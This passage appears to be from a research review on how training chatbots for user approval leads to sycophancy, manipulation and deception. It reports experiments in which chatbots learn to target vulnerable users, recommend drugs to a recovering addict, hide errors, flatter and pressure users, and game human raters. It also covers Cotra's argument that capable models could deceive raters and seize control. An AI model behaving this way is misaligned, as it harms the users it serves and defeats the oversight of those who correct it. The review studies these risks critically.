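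The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. It gave a yes or no in one version, worked from a list of principles in another, and scored harm on a five-point scale in a third. A fourth version kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the more successful ones didn't add up when they were combined.

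In the booking setting, the filter made the chatbot's deception subtler. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles all weekend would be tiring. The chatbot trained on approval alone invented dates and a price. The one trained with the filter had just failed to look up the tickets. Instead of admitting this, it used the user's own doubt, agreeing that subtitles can be tiring and suggesting a shorter film first. Nothing in this reply is false, and a friend might give the same advice. The filter failed to catch such replies even though its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as deception.

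In the therapy and political settings, the filter did remove most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway because it learned from borderline ones that the filter let through. Among these, the more indulgent replies presumably still got better ratings, so training kept favoring indulgence even after the worst examples were gone.

### Benchmarks and stated reasoning

A company would not have detected most of this with standard benchmarks. Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. The first sycophancy benchmark, a quiz, measures how much a chatbot's accuracy changes when users mention what they think the answer is. The second, the feedback benchmark, measures how much a chatbot's comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution depend on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity score is the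 chance that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

| Chatbot | Quiz | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy setting, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy setting, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy setting, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training, which makes sense because the benchmark questions don't contain the notes that triggered its harmful behaviour. The one trained with added safety data had the best scores of the four, so a company choosing among them by benchmark would have picked it, even though it still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. To detect targeting, testers would need to look at conversations like those in training, which usually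 only the developer has.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. In one case, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days was thinking of taking some to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that it should "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", and recommended the drug. When the notes instead described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it reasoned about the risks and suggested exercise or meditation.

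The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended it in most of its 20 attempts, and its reasoning led it to advise against the drug in only one. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They hadn't trained the reasoning, so the tendency to justify these replies must have come from training on the replies alone.

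These passages are weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate people. A model's written reasoning may not be what determines its answer. The prompt also told the chatbot to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached "the root", because milder prompts had produced vague explanations. A model pressed this hard for a deep motive may make one up. There is better evidence that asking a model to reason first doesn't reliably make it reconsider a reply that training has rewarded.

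### Simulated users and human evaluators

An obvious objection is that the victims were language models prompted to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues answer that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They also say that the simulation need only be realistic for a small minority, since the chatbot learned to target 2% of users. The second answer has some merit, but it relies on the run in which the notes made that minority easy to recognise. The researchers didn't test real users because repeatedly releasing and retraining a chatbot would be expensive and encouraging real people to relapse would be unethical.

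*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from human evaluators, who judged a model's answers to factual questions and its computer programs. RLHF taught the model to convince evaluators that it was right when it was wrong.

In a further experiment in the same study, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one, given only if an answer was correct or a program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the factual questions, the reward covered only the answers, so the model's explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. The results suggest that being right and seeming right are different skills, and that the reward determines which one a model improves at.

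This result makes it harder to dismiss feedback gaming as something that happens only to simulated people. Williams and colleagues call it a conservative estimate, since a model can't tailor its replies to an anonymous evaluator as it can to a user. That is reasonable if the question is whether people can be fooled. The result is weaker evidence of how much harm would follow, because overlooking a bug in a program is very different from being talked into a relapse. The evaluators' mistakes are also not evidence of targeting, because the model had learned to mislead people in general.

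Williams and colleagues note that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They suggest this training could have contributed. But these platforms offered companionship, which probably attracts more vulnerable people, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

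### Training for warmth

A developer might also make a chatbot friendlier without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten more warmly, with more empathy and validation but the same content as far as possible. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

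The warm models made more factual mistakes. Before this training, the models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. Afterwards, the error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflects particular models and the harder versions of the questions described below.

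Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the question. When users said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the chatbot or deferred to it. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to confirm a user's mistaken belief. In one example, a user who felt down asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model corrected them, while the warm one said it was sorry they felt that way and agreed that the Earth was flat.

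Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues admit that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

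Instructions can have a similar effect. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* also reports a test in which two models were instructed to be warm in their system prompts. Errors rose by as much as 14 points when users also stated a wrong belief, though the effect was smaller overall and less consistent than with training.

The results of this study point to imitation. They can't show that approval rewards exploitation, because no user rated anything. The researchers hypothesize that in human writing, warm language tends to appear together with softened truths and a reluctance to contradict. A model trained to write warmly may pick up those habits too. It would then be least reliable with sad users, even though no one had rewarded it for treating them differently. The effect on the lonely user could be much the same as if someone had,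 since he would get more agreement and less accuracy when he is least likely to check.

These errors aren't necessarily manipulation. A warm model that gets a trivia question wrong has misinformed its user, but it hasn't obviously bypassed the user's reasoning. The flat-Earth reply is a clearer case of manipulation because it offers sympathy instead of a reason.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

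Training can also make a model more inclined to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, examined when models try to persuade people without being asked to. It compared two ways of giving a model a personality trait. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the trait made it more likely to attempt this unrequested persuasion, but steering its activations towards the trait didn't reliably do so, whether or not the trait was related to persuasion.

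Researchers also fine-tuned a model only on examples of persuasion about harmless topics, and it became more likely to try to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones. As with the chatbot that learned to give bad advice and went on to lie about bookings, the behaviour spread to situations that training hadn't covered. A company that trains a model to sell gym memberships might therefore get one that also argues about vaccines, and checking that the sales examples were harmless wouldn't reveal the problem.

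Chang and colleagues trained directly on examples of persuasion, so their experiment doesn't show that rewarding approval would have the same effect. It also concerns how readily a model tries to persuade people, not whether it changes their minds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

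OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two statements, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes to memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

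An example with invented numbers shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.66 overall and the flattering one 0.56. If the two signals have equal weight, the scores are 0.60 and 0.65, and training starts to favour flattery. Only the weighting has changed, and the user ratings may still be useful for catching replies that went wrong.

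Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its standard pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model.

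OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training had also used as a reward signal. If people overrate flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the trial.

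Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. Its first statement said it would also change how it uses feedback, to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it would do less for someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot and remains satisfied with it.

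The case is good, though imperfect, evidence that approval from real users can push a widely used product towards sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't repeat the training to find out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But the explanation was unflattering to the company, which makes it more credible, and it fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation, including good results on tests that didn't measure the problem.

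Neither statement is evidence that GPT-4o targeted anyone, because neither compares how the model treated different kinds of users. A chatbot that agreed with everybody would validate a doubtful user's doubts and fuel an angry user's anger without identifying who was vulnerable. The closest hint of targeting is OpenAI's remark that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. To test for targeting, OpenAI would have had to send the same message from accounts with different stored memories, as Williams and colleagues did with the two versions of Mateo. The flattery was also fairly easy to detect because so many people received it. If only 2% of them had, the company might have taken longer than a weekend to notice, or might never have noticed.

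## How far tailored influence changes what people believe and do

Tailored influence may fail. A lonely user, for example, might find a model's offer of company at any hour cloying and call his sister instead. Experiments have shown fairly convincingly that a language model can change people's opinions in a single conversation, and sometimes their decisions about small sums of money. It is much less clear whether tailoring the model's words to the individual increases these effects, and hardly anyone has tested tailoring to a feeling that the model inferred during the conversation.

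In almost all of these experiments, researchers told the model what to aim for, so the results don't show how often training would give a model such an aim.

### Policies, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants considered a public policy question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. Others divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Everyone gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100.

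About a third of the participants then read six cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. In one version of the chat, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it not to deceive. In the other, they told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided what to do with a small bonus. They could donate part of it to a campaign group, invest it in the plan they had chosen, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement they had picked. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were made up, but participants learned this only at the end, so they chose as if the money was real.

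| Outcome | Read cards | Chat, covert goal only | Chat, told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched their preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched their preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked bonus money on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

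The percentages for switching include only people who initially disagreed with the position the cards or the model favoured. The model had its largest effect on investments, where it more than tripled the odds of a switch. Its effect on policy views was smaller but still clear. With supplements, the model did better than the cards only when it used manipulative cues on people who disagreed with it. Without those cues, it was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made Gemini stiff on health questions, since participants found it repetitive and less helpful there.

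Only the investment chats had a statistically significant effect on what people did with their bonus. This doesn't quite show that people obeyed the model, because they staked the money on their own final plan, even if the model had argued against it. The increase in staking might partly reflect greater confidence after a long discussion.

The experiments also lacked a group that talked to an honest chatbot. They compared a slanted conversation with slanted reading material, and a conversation lets people ask about whatever they don't understand. Akbulut and colleagues say this difference may help explain the result for investments. The figures are good evidence that a model can influence people, but they don't show how much of that influence was manipulation.

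The manipulative cues seem to have added little to Gemini's influence in the policy chats, the only chats in which the researchers counted them. Another language model found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it had been given only the covert goal. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or got them to sign a petition. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of mind, while maligning a group of people or casting doubt on sources of information was associated with more. These correlations don't show which cues work. For example, Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already refusing to change their mind.

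Cues are also hard to count. The judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Results from one country may not apply to another, because Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more willing to commit themselves on policy and health, but their existing beliefs strengthened less.

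### A hidden aim without special tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included an honest chatbot in their study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional difficulties. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or coping through self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again.

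One paper compared three chatbots. The first tried to help the user, the second had instructions to steer the user covertly towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. In emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone and 41.5% with the added tactics. In financial decisions, people did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. The figure for the helpful chatbot was either 28.3% or 35.8%, because the paper's results section and abstract give different numbers, but both are well below 60%.

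The tactics may still have made some difference. The study had six groups of roughly 40 people each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and ratings of financial options did shift somewhat more when the chatbot had the tactics. Still, the result fits what happened in the policy chats. A capable model apparently doesn't need a list of tactics, because it can work out how to argue for a goal on its own. This makes the worry about training more plausible, because a reward for keeping people talking wouldn't have to teach a model any particular technique.

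Users' opinions of the chatbots would have done little to reveal which ones had a hidden aim. In emotional decisions, 86.4% of people found the chatbot with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.1% for the honest one. If those opinions had been thumbs-up ratings used in training, they would have favored the honest chatbot by almost nothing. Users' approval similarly failed to stop the flattering GPT-4o update. People were somewhat more suspicious in decisions about money, where 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the chatbot with only a hidden aim, and 28.9% in the one that also had tactics. Nobody had asked them about this directly, so more may have noticed and not said so.

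People with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to harmful financial options, which would matter if a model learned to recognise such people. But the study examined many traits, so a single result with a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence. The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants risked none of their own money by accepting bad advice, so the percentages probably overstate how often people would follow such advice when buying a real product.

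### Models against champion debaters

A model's effect on opinion is easier to interpret when compared with a skilled person's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with people typing to the same kind of audience. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a neutral, non-political chat.

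Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also held a tournament for 1,154 such workers, and the best tenth or so moved people by 7.2 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points after choosing the topics themselves and spending about eight paid hours researching them. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, for an effect of about 13 points.

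Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions. They practised against the model and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which wasn't significantly better than before, and the model still led by 4.1 points.

The model's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. It seems to win mostly by presenting more information in the time available. If it were also especially good at inferring what each person wanted to hear, some of its lead should have survived the limit. Good debaters read their audience too, so the experiment can't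 rule out that the model has this skill, but it gives no evidence that the model is better at it than they are.

This kind of persuasion isn't obviously manipulative, because the researchers prompted the models to rely on information, which a person can examine. But someone who receives about 300 words of claims in each reply can't check many of them during a 14-minute conversation. An earlier large study of political persuasion also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Receiving more plausible claims than there is time to examine can weaken a person's reasoning, even if each claim looks like a reason.

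The same research provides unusually good evidence about behaviour, because its last experiment involved real donations to Save the Children. The models raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, but the canvassers worked by text and might do better face to face. Many people are also glad to donate to a children's charity, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could talk them into something they would regret.

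### Whether a profile of the person helps

The studies that do test tailoring have produced different results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write short messages suited to people's psychological profiles, such as an advertisement aimed at extraverts. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, these were significantly more persuasive than untailored messages. In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailored political messages of about 200 words. Shen and colleagues describe the gains over generic messages as mixed, because the generic messages were already persuasive.

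*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is probably the paper cited most often as proof that tailoring works. Participants debated an issue online with either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents had a few facts about them, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were about 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. Because that comparison changes both the type of opponent and what the opponent knew, the 81% doesn't measure the effect of the facts alone. GPT-4 without the facts had a smaller advantage over people that wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that the facts helped.

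The largest study of the question is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in 2025. They compared conversations in which the model did and didn't use information about the person, and found that using it increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. How a model was trained and prompted to argue had a much larger effect, and the most persuasive models made the most factual claims.

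| Study | What the model knew | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | A psychological profile | Untailored messages | Tailored messages were significantly more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Answers to a survey | Untailored messages | Mixed extra gains |
| Salvi and colleagues | A few demographic facts | Human opponents without those facts | About 81% higher odds of greater agreement |
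| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Information participants had supplied | The same kind of conversation without it | Less than one percentage point |

These results conflict less than they seem to. An advertisement has only a few sentences to interest someone, so a good guess about their personality may matter a lot. In a conversation, the person's replies show what they care about, so also giving the model a profile of them may add little. The topics differ too. A phone can appeal to extraverts and introverts for different reasons, but the evidence about a tax policy is much the same for everyone.

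All four studies also tailored messages to what people had written in a survey. None tested whether a model becomes more persuasive by noticing that someone is lonely tonight, or that they have begun to doubt a decision since their last message. A survey can show that someone is generally anxious, but exploiting unstated thoughts and feelings would often depend on what the person is thinking or feeling at that moment. The disagreement over personalisation is therefore mostly about how well models use survey answers, which is a different skill from noticing how the lonely user feels during a conversation.

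### Advice with a hidden aim

An experiment by Shen and colleagues came closer to his situation. It accompanies PUPPET, their classification of the ways a chatbot can manipulate people's emotions. Each of the 1,035 participants chose an everyday question about relationships, money, health, work or privacy and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The model had a hidden aim. A harmful aim might be to make the user depend on the chatbot, and its helpful counterpart would be to encourage them to seek support from people they know. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they believed a statement related to the model's aim.

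The researchers also asked everyone about their personality, values, goals and circumstances. In three of the six conditions, the model received these answers and had to use them without revealing that it had them. The table gives the average change in belief for each condition. Where the model had a hidden aim, a positive number means people moved towards that aim.

| Model's aim | With a profile | Without a profile |
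|---|---|---|
| Harmful and hidden | +10.4 | +9.7 |
| Helpful and hidden | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| None | −0.5 | +3.5 |

A model with a harmful hidden aim moved people by about 10 points, whether or not it had a profile of them. That is similar to the effect of a coached debater, though the topics and measurements were too different for a close comparison. A model with a helpful aim had no reliable effect. Most people already agree that it's good to rest or to see friends, so the model had little room to move them further. The difference therefore doesn't mean that harmful manipulation is more powerful.

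The four conditions with a hidden aim, taken together, differed from the two without one by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. Shen and colleagues report an average of 5.8 points for those four, but the groups were nearly equal in size, so the figures in the table imply an average of about 4.2. The separate averages are more informative, because combining the harmful and helpful aims hides the contrast between them.

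The profile made no significant difference, although the model did use it. Human raters who read a small sample of the conversations judged the ones with a profile clearly more personal. With harmful aims, the profile added 0.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4.6 points either way. The true benefit could be zero or as much as 5 points, which would make the manipulation 50% stronger. An experiment of this size could not detect a benefit of under one point, like the one in the large political study.

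The experiment also can't settle whether tailoring to feelings works, for a more basic reason. In every manipulative condition, with or without a profile, the instructions told the model to "attune to the user's emotional state". The experiment compares a model that has read the user's questionnaire with one that hasn't, but both could use whatever they inferred from the conversation, such as that someone sounded lonely. Perhaps the profile added so little because the conversation had already revealed most of what was useful, but the experiment can't confirm this. A direct test would need a version that ignored how users seemed to feel.

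In a smaller repeat of the study, with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beliefs changed by about as much as in the original, an average of close to 16 points in either direction. That average mostly measures how much people's ratings moved for any reason, including second thoughts and careless use of the slider, so it only weakly supports the claim that hidden aims work equally well with another model.

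### Predicting whose mind will change

A model that could predict how its words affect people would be better able to choose effective ones. Shen and colleagues gave four models the finished conversations, the statement and each person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in rating ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at best about a fifth of the variation between people. A typical prediction was off by 14 to 17 points.

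Part of this success may not have required any insight into persuasion. The models were given each person's starting position, and people who start near one end of a scale have little room to move except towards the other. The models were also given the users' replies, in which some people more or less said that they had changed their minds. Choosing a reply for its effect on someone is harder than judging a finished conversation.

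Adding the person's age, personality and other details substantially improved the predictions of only one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. This matches the finding that profiles didn't make the manipulation more effective. According to the paper's summary, models underestimate how much people change, but in its detailed results, GPT-4o predicted too little change while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B predicted too much.

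Existing methods for detecting manipulation did worse. Shen and colleagues tried several that look for manipulative tactics or language in a text, and none tracked changes in people's beliefs well. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar problem with manipulative cues. A user can ignore repeated guilt trips, or be persuaded by a calm, one-sided list of advantages. Finding out whether a chatbot influences people therefore requires measuring changes in what they believe or do.

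### A minority that averages conceal

A small average effect from tailoring doesn't rule out harm to a few people. In the training experiments on simulated users, the chatbot behaved well with most of them and exploited the 2% who rewarded it for doing so. A study of the general public is badly suited to finding harm concentrated in such a small group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tailoring increases a model's influence by 10 points for 2% of people and doesn't change it for the rest. The average increase is then 0.2 points. Shen and colleagues found that people's changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, researchers would need around 190,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the average increase. If they could recruit only the vulnerable 2%, they would need about 76 per group.

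Researchers have good reasons not to recruit people who are isolated, unwell or in crisis. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing for them, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm. As a result, the published averages come from fairly robust people discussing fairly safe subjects, and we can't use them to judge what a model could do to someone more vulnerable.

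Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with human persuaders across 49 groups of people. Models had a statistically significant lead of 3 to 9 points in 45 of them, and the lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But the groups were based on traits such as politics and personality in a general sample, so they are unlikely to isolate the few people who would take a chatbot's advice about drugs.

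Every experiment so far in this section also measured the effect of only one conversation, usually within minutes. The lonely user might talk to the same chatbot every evening for a year. Its influence could build up as it learns more about him, or fade as he gets used to its habits, and we can't tell which from a single session.

### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, come closer to that situation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to users' farewells from six popular apps. In roughly two out of five replies, the chatbot used emotional pressure, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

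They then tested these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. A company that rewarded its model for longer sessions would therefore encourage these replies, while one that measured how many customers stayed for a year might discourage at least the clumsier ones.

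A chatbot needs very little insight to use these farewells, because it can use the same line on everybody and a person who types "goodbye" has already stated an intention. The study is good evidence that crude pressure at the right moment changes what people do, but it isn't evidence of tailoring to unstated feelings. The audit can't show whether developers asked for these replies, training on engagement favoured them, or the models were imitating clingy characters in fiction. The people in the experiments were also not leaving a companion they had known for months. An attached user might stay much longer, or might be familiar enough with the trick to resist it.

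Logs of long relationships with chatbots exist, but they come from unusual people. In 2026, Stanford researchers published an analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 users who had volunteered for the study. The messages can show in detail how a conversation develops over months and which kinds of remark tend to occur together. But 19 volunteers don't represent the millions of people who use chatbots, so the study can't show how common these patterns are. It also had no comparison group. If a user grew more isolated as the chatbot grew more affectionate, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the user may have turned to the chatbot because his life was already getting worse.

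Claims that chatbots make people attached or addicted have the same problem, and a 2026 review concludes that neither has been proven. Heavy users may well be lonelier than others, but lonely people also have more reason to use a companion app. To tell cause from effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a companion that lets them leave or one that tries to keep them talking, then follow them for months. That would mean deliberately giving some lonely people the worse version, and the same ethical obstacle limited the training experiments to simulated users.

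## Why this is a problem for alignment in general

A lonely user may rate a chatbot highly because it helped him, or because he has come to depend on it. The developer can't tell which from the rating. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people want and value. It has the same problem because its methods mostly rely on what people say, choose and rate as evidence of what they want. If a system can influence these responses, they are no longer independent evidence of whether it serves people well.

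Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a chatbot's conversations serve the user well, and that users approve of 80% of these and 20% of the rest. Overall approval is then 50%, and a conversation with a thumbs-up has an 80% chance of being a good one. If the model learns to win approval for 80% of the bad conversations too, overall approval rises to 80%, but a conversation with a thumbs-up now has only a 50% chance of being good. Any conversation picked at random has the same chance, so a thumbs-up no longer helps the developer tell good conversations from bad ones.

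Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem. Random mistakes by different users tend to cancel out, but here one model pushes everyone's mistakes in the same direction, so more ratings would reduce the random error but leave the shared bias.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a close relationship with a chatbot can change both what a person wants and how they judge whether they are getting it. The lonely user, for example, might come to want less human company and to believe that the chatbot understands him better than his sister does. A developer who assumes that his wants and judgement stay fixed will misinterpret his satisfaction with the chatbot.

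### Raters and safety testers

A model could also influence paid annotators and safety testers. For example, an annotator judging a summary of a long contract may never read the contract and may rely on how careful the summary sounds. Williams and colleagues expect all feedback to be at least somewhat imperfect and gameable. They present their experiments with simulated users as a small-scale example of how alignment can fail when developers optimise for something that looks reasonable.

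*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that training teaches models to fool human raters, but it is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) reviewed the code and found major bugs. The bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers didn't intend. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

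Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also co-led the experiments on simulated users, so he is hardly a sceptic. But Wen and colleagues' study is weak evidence until someone repeats the other experiments with working code. That leaves less evidence from real people, mainly the imperfect case of the GPT-4o update and the preference for agreement in public reward models.

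People who check a finished model face a similar problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for not acknowledging that success in aligning a model and in assessing its alignment may depend on each other. If training had left the model misaligned, the assessment would probably also have been less reliable. In auditing games, investigators look for what is wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. In the games cited in the assessment, they failed to catch one such model that was about as capable as Mythos. A pass is informative only if a misaligned model would probably have failed, just as a thumbs-up is informative only if a bad conversation would probably not have got one. Redwood Research considers models at this level unlikely to cause a catastrophe and is more concerned about later ones.

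### Learning what raters want to see

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), applied this reasoning to systems far more capable than a chatbot. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it largely according to human judgement. She assumes that this training is enough to produce a model that can do scientific research by itself, and that the company keeps making the model more powerful while taking only basic safety measures. She asks what would happen in this scenario, without claiming that a company would really behave this way.

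Cotra argues that a model able to do machine learning research would also understand its own training. It could learn a lot from its ratings about what raters look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they share. Whenever the raters were wrong and the model knew it, an honest answer would get a lower rating than the one they believed. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get higher ratings by hiding this than by saying so. She calls this strategy "playing the training game", which means making one's behaviour look as good as possible to the raters and knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever that leads to higher ratings.

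In her view, more thoughtful raters would change which mistakes the model could exploit, but the incentive to exploit them would remain. An honest model could at best match the reward of one playing the training game, and only if training never included a case where the model could tell that deceiving its raters would increase its reward.

Cotra doesn't think flattering the raters is catastrophic in itself, since students and employees do it all the time. She worries about many copies of such a model doing work that people can no longer follow. In that situation, a model that had learned to get high ratings by whatever means worked might do better by taking control from its raters than by pleasing them. She thinks a model with other motives would probably also want to escape the raters' control.

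| Step in the argument | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Raters make predictable mistakes | Good evidence |
| Training on their ratings can teach a model to exploit those mistakes | Good evidence with simulated users, weaker with real people |
| Models learn to reason about who is judging them and what the judges want | Evidence from several recent models |
| A model that learns this will apply it far beyond its training tasks | Mixed evidence, including one test in which it spread only a little |
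| A capable enough model would try to take control | Argument only |

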